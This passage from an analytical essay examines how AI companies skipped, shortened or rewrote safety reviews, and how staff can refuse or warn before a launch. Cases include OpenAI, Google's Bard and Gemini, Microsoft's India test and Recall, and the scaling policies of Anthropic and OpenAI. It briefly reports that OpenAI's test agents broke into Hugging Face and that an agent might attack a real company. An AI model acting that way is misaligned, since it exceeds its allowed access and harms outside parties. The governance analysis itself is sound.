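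The Financial Times' sources also complained that OpenAI had promised to retrain its models on specialist material, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous they could become, but had done so only with older, weaker models. They added that testers sometimes examined a checkpoint, an unfinished version of the model. METR, for example, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. OpenAI said checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. METR also called its time with the o3 model short, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, but didn't mean that it had less time than with o3's predecessor, o1.

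OpenAI released o3 a few days after the Financial Times story. That summer it did run the retraining tests on its open-weight model, and delayed the release while it worked. The promise of more time was harder to keep because it didn't specify how much. A minimum of four weeks between the final version and the launch would have given the testers a specific commitment to cite in April 2025.

### An overruled reviewer at Google

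Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who had tried Bard had warned against it. Gustafson's *Google Bard AI Chatbot Raises Ethical Concerns From Employees* reproduces part of the article, which drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. One employee said Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another said its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. A third, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch."

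Members of Google's AI governance team wrote a risk evaluation that found Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"* cites a Bloomberg report that the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders from other groups had made it. HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless* reports that Google launched Bard anyway, labeled it "experimental" and added what it called "appropriate disclaimers".

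Somebody has to be able to overrule a reviewer, or a single cautious employee could block any product indefinitely. The important question is whether Google's senior leaders saw the finding that Bard wasn't ready. If they read it and accepted the risk, the decision was theirs to make, though others can criticise it. If the governance team's leader had already set the finding aside, they may have approved the launch without knowing how strongly the reviewers objected. Bloomberg's account and Gennai's answer fit either possibility. A signed exception with the original objection attached would have shown what the leaders knew when they approved the launch.

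The disclaimers were also poorly suited to the danger. A warning that answers may be inaccurate is much less help to a diver who has been told to surface too fast than to someone who is checking the date of a battle and has time to look elsewhere.

Bloomberg's sources also said that staff working on AI ethics had been told "not to get in the way" of the new tools, according to 9to5Google. A Google spokesman replied that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. In May 2023 Google removed Bard's waiting list and opened it to more than 180 countries and territories, while still calling it an experiment.

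### A skipped review in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The Indian news site Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

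The joint review failed, and so did the reporting that would have let OpenAI's directors notice. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told the directors that winter that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one.

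Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed it. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi also treats a 2026 New Yorker investigation as confirmation. Neither company has fully explained publicly why the review didn't happen.

In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. If engineers switched that trial to GPT-4, they may have thought of it as an upgrade rather than a release, which might explain the skipped review. This is a guess, but the email assistant could skip a review in the same way when its supplier replaces the model, because nobody would think of that as a launch.

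Early testers complained about the Bing chatbot before it became notorious in February 2023 for a disturbing conversation with a New York Times journalist. It isn't clear how many of them were talking to GPT-4, so their complaints aren't evidence of what the joint board would have found. But they do show that users experience a public test as a release.

According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the India test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, and McCauley and Toner soon left the board. The episode came up again in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against the company. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the case concerned the company's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict was not a judgment on the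 skipped review.

### Relabelling a release at Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and within days offered it to free users of its chatbot. It published no model card at launch, although Google researchers had helped invent model cards in 2018 and the company had promised governments to report publicly on its models' safety. Google told TechCrunch that it publishes a card when a model becomes generally available, and that it had already tested and red-teamed this one.

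There is a reasonable case for not writing a detailed report on an experimental model, since the model may change within weeks and the report would soon be out of date. The "experimental" label also warns users to expect faults. But the risk depends on who can use a model and what it can do, and an attacker gets the same help from an experimental model as from a finished one.

Google published the model card in mid-April, about three weeks after release, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. A longer technical report followed. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments. Google said it had kept them. It released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card in November 2025, even though it called that model a "preview".

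OpenAI used a different label in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its name for a safety report, on the grounds that the model was not a frontier model. That may well have been true, since OpenAI already had more capable models. The weakness in both cases is that the company chose the label that decided which rule applied. A rule can avoid this by depending on facts, for example by requiring a system card for any model that more than 1,000 people outside the company can use.

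### Microsoft Recall and the cost of a late review

On 3 May 2024, a month after a US government review board criticised Microsoft, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff to put security above everything else, including new features. He wrote that employees who faced a trade-off between security and another priority should "do security".

On 20 May Microsoft announced Recall, the main selling point of a new line of Windows computers that would go on sale on 18 June. Recall took a picture of the screen every few seconds, used AI to make the pictures searchable, and stored everything on the computer. A user could ask for the blue dress they had seen last week and find the page where it appeared. Microsoft had not first tested Recall in the Windows Insider programme, through which volunteers try new features.

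Security researchers got Recall running before the launch date. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that it kept the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database that a program running in the user's account could read. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a small tool called TotalRecall that copied the data out. Microsoft had said that a thief would need to have the computer and log in to it. Disk encryption did protect a stolen laptop that was switched off, but once the owner had logged in, the computer decrypted the disk for every program the owner ran, including malware.

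Microsoft announced changes to Recall on 7 June. On 13 June, the day Brad Smith testified in Congress, it withdrew Recall from the launch, and the computers went on sale without it. In September Microsoft described a new design, which its own attack team had tested for months and an outside firm had examined. Volunteers got the new version in November, and the general release began on 25 April 2025.

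| The design of May 2024 | What could go wrong | The version released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | The computer recorded people who had never chosen it | Off until the user turns it on |
| Readable database in the user's account | Malicious software could copy weeks of screen text | Encrypted data, processed in an isolated part of memory |
| No fresh check of identity | Anyone at an unlocked computer could search the history | The user must prove their identity through Windows Hello, which can use a face or fingerprint |
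| No filter for passwords or card numbers | One theft could expose bank accounts | A filter tries to leave them out, though it missed some in early tests |

These flaws were obvious. Criminals commonly use software that steals files from a logged-in account, so a threat model written at the design stage should have ranked that attack near the top. Microsoft could have changed the database at that stage by revising its plan, but by June 2024 it had to rebuild a finished feature it had already advertised, and the release came ten months late.

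Microsoft's redesign of Recall didn't fully restore trust. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall by default from capturing Signal's windows, because Signal's developers didn't think Microsoft had given apps enough control. Microsoft hasn't published what the redesign cost.

In Microsoft's defence, it held the product back before ordinary customers had it, and the 2025 version is far more secure. The withdrawal also fits Nadella's memo. But Microsoft acted after outsiders had published the flaws, and those outsiders had only four weeks between the announcement and the planned release. The public does not know what Microsoft's internal reviewers concluded before May. They may have missed the flaws, which would call for better threat models, or reported them and been overruled, which would call for a stronger veto.

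### When a company changes the rule

A company that can't meet its own release rule can also rewrite it. This is more honest than ignoring the rule, because outsiders can read the new text and object. But it can do more lasting damage than skipping a single review, because the weaker rule applies to every later launch.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published safety goals, regular risk reports and more outside review.

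Supporters of the change inside Anthropic argued that the old policy had wrongly assumed tests would reveal a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections because it could no longer show that a model would be of little help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. Nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the danger was high. If a company stopped work while the evidence was this unclear, the supporters argued, it might persuade nobody else to stop, and less careful rivals would catch up.

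The next level of the old policy also looked out of reach. People in the company understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves, and thought their models might need that protection within two years. Supporters saw no way to achieve it in time except by pausing, perhaps for years. They also thought fixed requirements had drawn effort away from ordinary security work and towards a few measures named in the policy. METR, which helped develop such policies in 2023, had already suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if its rivals wouldn't stop, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

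Critics replied that the new policy leaves every costly decision to the company. An outside evaluator can call a model dangerous but can't stop its release, and a risk report only helps if someone acts on it. They predicted that Anthropic would abandon any safeguard that required a delay of months. Some also argued that since even the policy's supporters accept that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves, Anthropic should say this much more loudly and campaign for binding law.

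The supporters' best point is that a rule nobody can meet will fail when the company needs it most. But their own account contains evidence for fixed rules. They credit the old policy with making Anthropic build much stronger filters against requests for help with weapons, which took work from many teams with other priorities. That requirement was difficult but achievable. Anthropic could have replaced the impossible requirements with difficult ones and kept the pledge to stop if it missed them.

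Later events count partly against the critics. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model for months in 2026, which its chief executive said reduced its lead, and postponed its next training run in November. These decisions show that it will accept a delay without the old pledge, but not what it would do if a delay threatened to put it behind its rivals, the situation the new text was written for. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones is easier to check than the old pledge, because it doesn't depend on judging whether safeguards are adequate, but it is much less demanding.

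#### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the same week it released o3. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

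The argument for the exception is that a safeguard prevents little harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives detailed instructions for an attack, a refusal from OpenAI's model mostly sends the user to the rival. Admitting the exception publicly is better than making it quietly, because reporters and regulators would know to ask questions.

The objection is that the clause ties OpenAI's standard to the least careful serious developer. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, OpenAI's score 9, and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 4. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 5, but no lower. If another developer then released a model at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. A less careful developer may already exist. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers got a former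 employee, Rosie Campbell, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI.

Two other changes in the same revision drew criticism. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It planned to handle them through its terms of use and other policies instead. Persuasion was the category in which GPT-4o had scored highest a year earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the framework no longer required tests of retrained versions of a model, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. The Financial Times' sources had said these tests were missing.

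In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", in a statement quoted by Zvi. That commits the company to adding to the framework but doesn't settle the future of the clause about rivals. That summer, however, OpenAI slowed its own work while its rivals continued.

### Normalisation of deviance

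The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a more gradual kind of failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

Engineers had first seen an O-ring damaged by hot gas in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design didn't allow for any such damage. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they did the same. Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch. Each safe return made the damage look more like an ordinary feature of the shuttle.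 She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept something their own standards once ruled out.

The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. For 24 successes in a row, the calculation used earlier for hostile emails gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of disaster per flight. Either a very safe vehicle or one that fails on average every eighth or ninth flight could produce that record.

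Vaughan found that managers mostly followed the rules, which had come to allow each new level of damage, whereas the usual story is that they broke the rules to keep to a schedule. The evening before the launch fits her account less neatly. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Much like Bard's reviewers, the engineers knew that something was wrong and lost the argument.

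The idea therefore applies when people repeatedly depart from the standard, nothing bad follows, and those responsible come to think the departure is acceptable. The AI cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Did it happen repeatedly? | Did people come to accept it? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tests at OpenAI | Yes, in 2024 and 2025 | The company defended it, but some staff objected both times | Fairly good |
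| "Experimental" releases at Google | Yes, with Bard and Gemini 2.5 Pro | By 2025 the label was an official reason to publish the card later | Partial |
| Bard's overruled evaluation | One known decision | No, the reviewers objected at once | Poor |
| The India test | One known test | A researcher said it was "completely ignored", which is not the same as accepted | Poor |
| Recall | One product | Too little is known about the internal review | Unclear |
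| The rewritten policies | Once at each company | The companies argued for the change in public | Poor |

OpenAI's short tests come closest to showing a drift in standards. In 2024 its staff called a week of testing something to avoid, and by 2025 the company was describing even shorter tests as a good balance. Better automation could also explain that change. To tell which explanation is right, someone would need to run the slower tests on a model that had passed the fast ones and count the problems the fast ones missed.

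The rewritten policies are a poor example of unnoticed drift, because people knew they were changing them. The changes could still start such a drift, though. New employees will learn the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy as the normal standard, and may judge the next change against that version instead of the one from 2023.

The email assistant could drift in the same way through its exception for slow alerts at night. The limit was 15 minutes and the alert took 50. After a month without a leak, the risk owner renews the exception. After three months, someone proposes raising the limit to 60 minutes because 50 has caused no problems, and the assistant then passes without an exception. But if nobody attacked it at night during those months, the lack of leaks doesn't show that a 50-minute alert is fast enough. The renewal form should therefore list the original limit, the number of earlier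 renewals and the number of attacks that tested the protection. If there were no such attacks, the months without a leak should not count as a reason to renew.

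## How staff can refuse to ship

If a formal review yields to pressure to ship, an employee who knows about a fault and refuses to help launch the product may be the last person who can hold it back. Some industries give workers stop-work authority, a recognised right to halt work they judge unsafe without asking permission. An AI company can write a similar right into its release process, but whether staff can use it depends on the details of that right.

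An engineer can refuse to ship by withholding their own work or signature, or by using a right to stop the launch. An engineer who warns tells someone else about the danger, such as a director, a regulator or a reporter, who then has to act. Resigning may draw attention to the danger, but it ends the engineer's access to the evidence and any power to stop the launch. Of the three, only refusing can directly block the email assistant's launch, and only if the company's rules give it that effect. Without that right, an engineer can decline to switch the assistant on, but the manager can ask a colleague to do it.

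### How other fields stop work

Staff need to know who may stop the work, on what grounds, whether the stop takes effect immediately, who may lift it, and how the company protects the person who called it. The rules on these points differ across four fields.

| Field | Who may stop the work, and why | Immediate effect | Who lifts the stop | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore drilling | Anyone, over an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | Everyone told to stop must do so | The person with "ultimate work authority", who records the decision in writing | The rule forbids reprisals |
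| Toyota's production line | Any line worker, over a threat to quality | Help arrives, and the line stops if the problem continues | A second pull of the cord, after the repair | Pulling the cord is part of the job |
| NASA's Formal Dissent | Anyone can object to a decision they think is against NASA's interests | Higher managers review it, with no automatic stop | Managers decide, up to the head of the agency | NASA forbids retribution |
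| Google's example launch freeze | Nobody has to object, because a count of failures triggers it | Releases stop, except urgent and security fixes | The service meets its target again | Nobody has to be the objector |

The offshore rule dates from April 2013, according to the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. Three years earlier, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig had killed 11 workers. Under the rule, workers can refuse their own task or stop other people's, and any argument comes after the work has stopped. But the worker who stopped the job has no say in when it restarts. The person with ultimate work authority can restart it as soon as they decide that the danger doesn't exist. Workers can therefore interrupt a job but can't veto it. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, reports one adviser's view that a worker who still thinks the job is unsafe should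 get other work, with no retribution.

When a worker pulls Toyota's cord, the line halts only if nobody solves the problem within the time allotted to that job, according to Lean Blog (2024). Even then, only one segment stops, because buffers between segments keep the others running. Toyota says a second pull restarts the line once the team has dealt with the problem. The company's British guide, *Andon*, describes every worker as an expert in their field who may stop the line. Since most pulls disrupt production very little, a worker can pull the cord over a small doubt.

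Dissent takes more work at NASA. NASA (2023) gives team members three choices: agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The dissenter and the opposing side first write down together the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations. They present this to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal level by level up to the Administrator. A manager who rejects a dissent during an appeal has to explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of slides, rules out mere preferences such as "The other alternative is better."

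A dissent doesn't automatically stop a launch, so one raised two days beforehand might still be unresolved at liftoff. As a separate safeguard, NASA requires managers to get formal agreement from its technical authorities for engineering, safety and health before accepting a safety risk. These authorities' funding is independent of the projects they oversee. If the risk is to people, those who will take it must also agree.

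US aviation law protects reviewers from their own managers. Aircraft makers employ engineers who carry out certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), though their employer wants the aircraft approved. A December 2020 law, published by govinfo, makes it illegal for supervisors at makers of large aircraft to interfere with this work, and those who do personally face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats, harassment and assigning duties that conflict with the certification work. Engineers report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and passes cases to the FAA. Under a related section, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the company can't forbid engineers from contacting the FAA directly. The law's main weakness is that it covers only "blatant or egregious" statements and behaviour, so it probably doesn't stop a manager from politely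 asking every day when the approval will be ready.

Google's version relies on a rule, so staff don't need courage to stop a release. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service that promises to handle 99.9% of requests correctly, so it may fail 0.1% of them, or 1,000 in a million, over four weeks. If it exceeds this budget, the team halts releases until the service is back within its target. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. The policy describes the freeze as permission to concentrate on reliability, not a punishment. Google Cloud (2018) still calls a freeze a last resort. In a worked example from Google Cloud, engineers get an alert on about day 5, bring in the developers on day 7, and stop releases only on day 20, after a first repair has failed.

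### What an AI company can borrow

Stopping first and arguing later suits software launches even better than drilling, because a drilling crew has to make the well safe before it can stop, while the email assistant's makers only have to leave the product switched off. The offshore rule's grounds for stopping work suit software less well. An "imminent" danger is one that a worker can see coming, but a flaw in the assistant might leak a file in its first hour or its second year. The rule also doesn't cover data theft. The assistant's makers should tie the right to refuse to their release criteria and threat model, so that an engineer can stop the launch by showing an unmet criterion or an untested route out of the system.

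A freeze based on an error budget works for frequent failures that a computer can count, such as late alerts. A rare disaster would barely affect the budget, just as it would barely affect DORA's failure rates, because sending one takeover file to a criminal would use only one failure from a budget of 1,000. Google's exemption for security fixes still makes sense here, because blocking them would leave existing users exposed.

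A Toyota team leader can solve many problems within a job's normal time, but an engineer who finds a new prompt injection may need days. Toyota's cord is still a useful model because pulling it brings help before it brings a dispute. Aviation's ban on conflicting duties is also worth copying, since a security lead who has to prepare the launch demonstration while reviewing the product will struggle to do both honestly. But the assistant's security lead has no equivalent of the FAA to call, so the company has to provide a way to raise problems without going through the managers who want the launch.

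Frontier developers sometimes face a danger much closer to the kind offshore workers face. If an AI agent in a test starts attacking a real company, anyone watching should be able to stop it at any hour without first finding a manager. They can do so only if they know about the attack, and OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face about a week late.

### Whether workers use the right

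A company can give its workers the right to refuse and still punish them for using it. Shortly before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a review of safety culture found that only 46.3% of the workers asked felt they could report, without fear of reprisal, a risky situation they had caused themselves, for example by dropping an object (National Academies, *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment*, 2018, the record of a workshop). People may find it easier to report a danger they didn't cause, so this figure doesn't directly measure willingness to stop work.

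Donald Holmstrom, a former official of the US Chemical Safety Board, told the workshop that the rig's main safety programmes focused on personal injuries and overlooked the hazards that cause explosions. Workers also feared that the reports could get people fired. The board recommended letting workers call in the regulator when a decision to stop work remained in dispute. Holmstrom added that some offshore regulations still didn't apply to contractors, who employ most of the workers on drilling rigs. An AI company that uses contract testers could easily leave them out of its rules too. The National Academies' *Important Messages and Potential Next Steps* (2018) quotes another participant who considered the wider use of stop-work authority a success, as long as people are able to use it.

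Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* (2026) surveyed 501 offshore oil and gas workers in early 2025. A quarter said management pressured workers not to raise health and safety issues, against 16% in a broader survey of 3,043 Australian workers. The report describes this as "approximately 19% higher", but its chart shows a gap of nine percentage points. Even more of the offshore workers worried that raising an issue could harm their job security (72%, against 42% in the broader survey).

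These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference. The offshore respondents were union members who chose to answer, while the broader survey used a panel selected to resemble the workforce. The unions were also campaigning for stronger offshore safety law. Still, a fear shared by 72% of those who replied is a serious problem for any procedure that relies on one person speaking up.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study in which a researcher accompanied six repair crews, ten operators in all, at an Australian water utility. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew. They found this easy when they could treat it as choosing the best way to finish the job, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision.

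Written procedures had limited effect. A checklist could make a crew consider stopping, but the crew usually carried on if the next crew would face the same problem. Havinga and colleagues also point out that a stop-work policy can create an obligation to stop, which lets a company blame workers who didn't do so before an accident.

In an earlier study, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) concluded that stopping work depends on circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. Havinga and colleagues report that focus group participants in that study mentioned fear of other people's reactions, doubts about their own credibility, and job security. Some found a formal policy useful because they could give it as their reason for stopping.

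Unlike the water crews, a team launching an AI product usually has nowhere else to send a job. But the assistant's makers can prepare an alternative in advance, such as a version that only writes drafts. An engineer who is afraid to call for cancelling Monday's launch may be willing to suggest launching the drafts-only version that day instead.

### Technology workers who object

Research suggests that technology workers often find it easier to notice a problem than to get it fixed. In *It's About Power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21, across five continents. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Insecure jobs and company incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. The participants weren't a random sample of the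 profession, so the study can't show how common these obstacles are.

Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), studied people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found ethics hard to express in the metrics that managers rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Without formal authority, they had to persuade colleagues one at a time, and objecting carried a high personal risk. A release gate helps with part of this, because a security lead whose signature is required can hold up a launch without first winning colleagues over.

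Ali and colleagues found that the risks of raising concerns may be greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a newer survey of 217 software practitioners, found that women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others. If both findings hold generally, the people most likely to notice a problem may also have the most to lose by raising it.

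A shared financial reward can also keep a whole team quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on dishonesty in groups that share a reward, and suggests that a model's launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. If everyone on the assistant's team gets a bonus for launching on time, an engineer who stops the launch costs their teammates that bonus.

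### Channels inside AI companies

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The following month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies for four things:

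- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed

Companies have met some of these requests. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and has a hotline for anonymous reports. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The policy also let staff anonymously report possible breaches of it. xAI promises anonymous internal reporting and protection from retaliation in its framework. Stelling and colleagues score the framework's provisions for speaking up at 75%, but note that they give little detail. The framework's provision on reports to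 government covers only "imminent threats to public safety", which may exclude a danger that grows over several months.

A former employee who is free to call a launch reckless may still have a contract that requires them to keep the test results confidential. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that such contracts can make staff hesitate to share information even with reviewers the company has invited in, and suggests that managers explain exactly what staff may share.

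Anonymity is less useful in a small team. If only three people tested the mail server's rule, a detailed report about that rule practically identifies its author. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers in several industries and found that only 13% had reported anonymously. Over 90% were insiders, and they tended to turn to more independent, external bodies over time. Speaking out harmed their careers in 43–57% of cases, and four received death threats. Well-documented cases may be more dramatic than most, so these figures probably overstate the danger of an ordinary internal report.

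Staff can also use a dissent channel without anything changing. *Stifling Dissent*, by the US watchdog group POGO, found few public examples of change resulting from federal agencies' dissent channels. NASA claims in older slides that it has numerous examples of dissents that led to changes. Both could be true, because POGO looked across many agencies and successful dissents may never become public. POGO distinguishes channels that only inform leaders from those that investigate a dispute and reach a conclusion. An AI company needs the second kind, with a deadline before the launch.

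### What the law protects

An AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal acts, so an employee who reports such a release may have no protection.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, closes part of that gap for frontier developers. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the conduct is otherwise lawful, and those who report breaches of the act. Because the act requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, skipping a promised test can be a breach. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority,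 or a manager or qualifying colleague with power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates.

SB 53's protection is still narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and outside contractors. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The hypothetical $300 million leak from the email assistant wouldn't qualify, and a company that only rents a model isn't normally a frontier developer. The law doesn't list reporters among the people an employee may tell, and it protects disclosures but not refusals to work. California's general labour law protects workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but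 that doesn't help if the launch is lawful.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up internal reporting channels, acknowledge reports within seven days and respond within three months. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including data protection and network security, so it could protect a tester who reports that the assistant exposes customers' personal data. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself.

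The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful. It doesn't cover dangers that no EU rule addresses. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies can't breach those duties before they take effect. A worker who goes public keeps protection in some circumstances, for example if an earlier report brought no appropriate action or the public is in imminent danger.

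The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would come closest to covering dangerous but lawful conduct. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law. Workers who lost their jobs could seek reinstatement and double back pay. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, it would protect people who report a danger but wouldn't give them the power to stop a launch.

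### What staff did in 2026

The best-known objections of 2026 were warnings and resignations. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over safety. NDTV reported that he gave up money by leaving before his shares vested. Nolan reported that he later spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people there called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

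Eleven days later, Amodei proposed a legal limit on that practice. Nolan describes the proposal as a response to some of the safety community's concerns. Several other prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and a coalition had declared that the company was not a safe laboratory. It isn't possible to say how much Coxon's resignation contributed to the proposal. Leaving made it easier for him to criticise the company in public, but he could no longer object to a particular model from inside the company.

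In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits first.

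Mills's article is strong evidence of disagreement inside the companies and weaker evidence of how widespread it is. Mills spoke to people inside and outside the companies, but the article doesn't say how many worked at each company or whether any of them had tried to stop a release. A single resentful worker couldn't explain the reports, but readers can't check what each source had seen.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...* notes that the article gave no executive's response to the specific charge about profits. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company explains what an employee can do if they think a launch is unsafe.

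The Axios interviews, like the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that staff signed in 2026, put pressure on executives but left the release decision with them. The interviews also got politicians' attention. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Senator Brian Schatz, a sponsor of the whistleblower bill, called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act.

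The public record probably undercounts successful refusals. If an engineer stops a launch and colleagues fix the fault within days, nobody has a reason to call a reporter. In one rare case, outsiders learned that researchers' objections had contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The case against a veto for everyone

Giving every employee a veto would make a mistaken refusal very likely. Suppose 200 people work on the email assistant, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a given launch. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Most employees also know only one part of the product, so a programmer might block the launch over a flaw that another team's mail-server rule already covers.

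Keeping the stop short answers most of this objection. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost $12 million, so a two-day delay would cost about $570,000 at that rate. An incident would do $300 million of harm. If everyone's losses are counted, a two-day stop is worth its cost when it has more than about one chance in 525 of preventing such an incident. If the makers count only their own $100 million share, the stop needs more than about one chance in 175. These numbers are also invented, and missing a publicly announced date could cost more. But the example shows why a company can tolerate many false alarms if it resolves each one quickly.

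Staff could also misuse a veto, for example by blocking a rival team's product or threatening to block a launch unless they are promoted. A company can limit this by requiring anyone who uses the veto to give their name and some evidence, and by not letting anyone stop the same launch twice on the same facts. It should punish only people who knowingly submit false evidence. If it also punishes honest mistakes, staff will wait to object until they are certain, which is usually too late.

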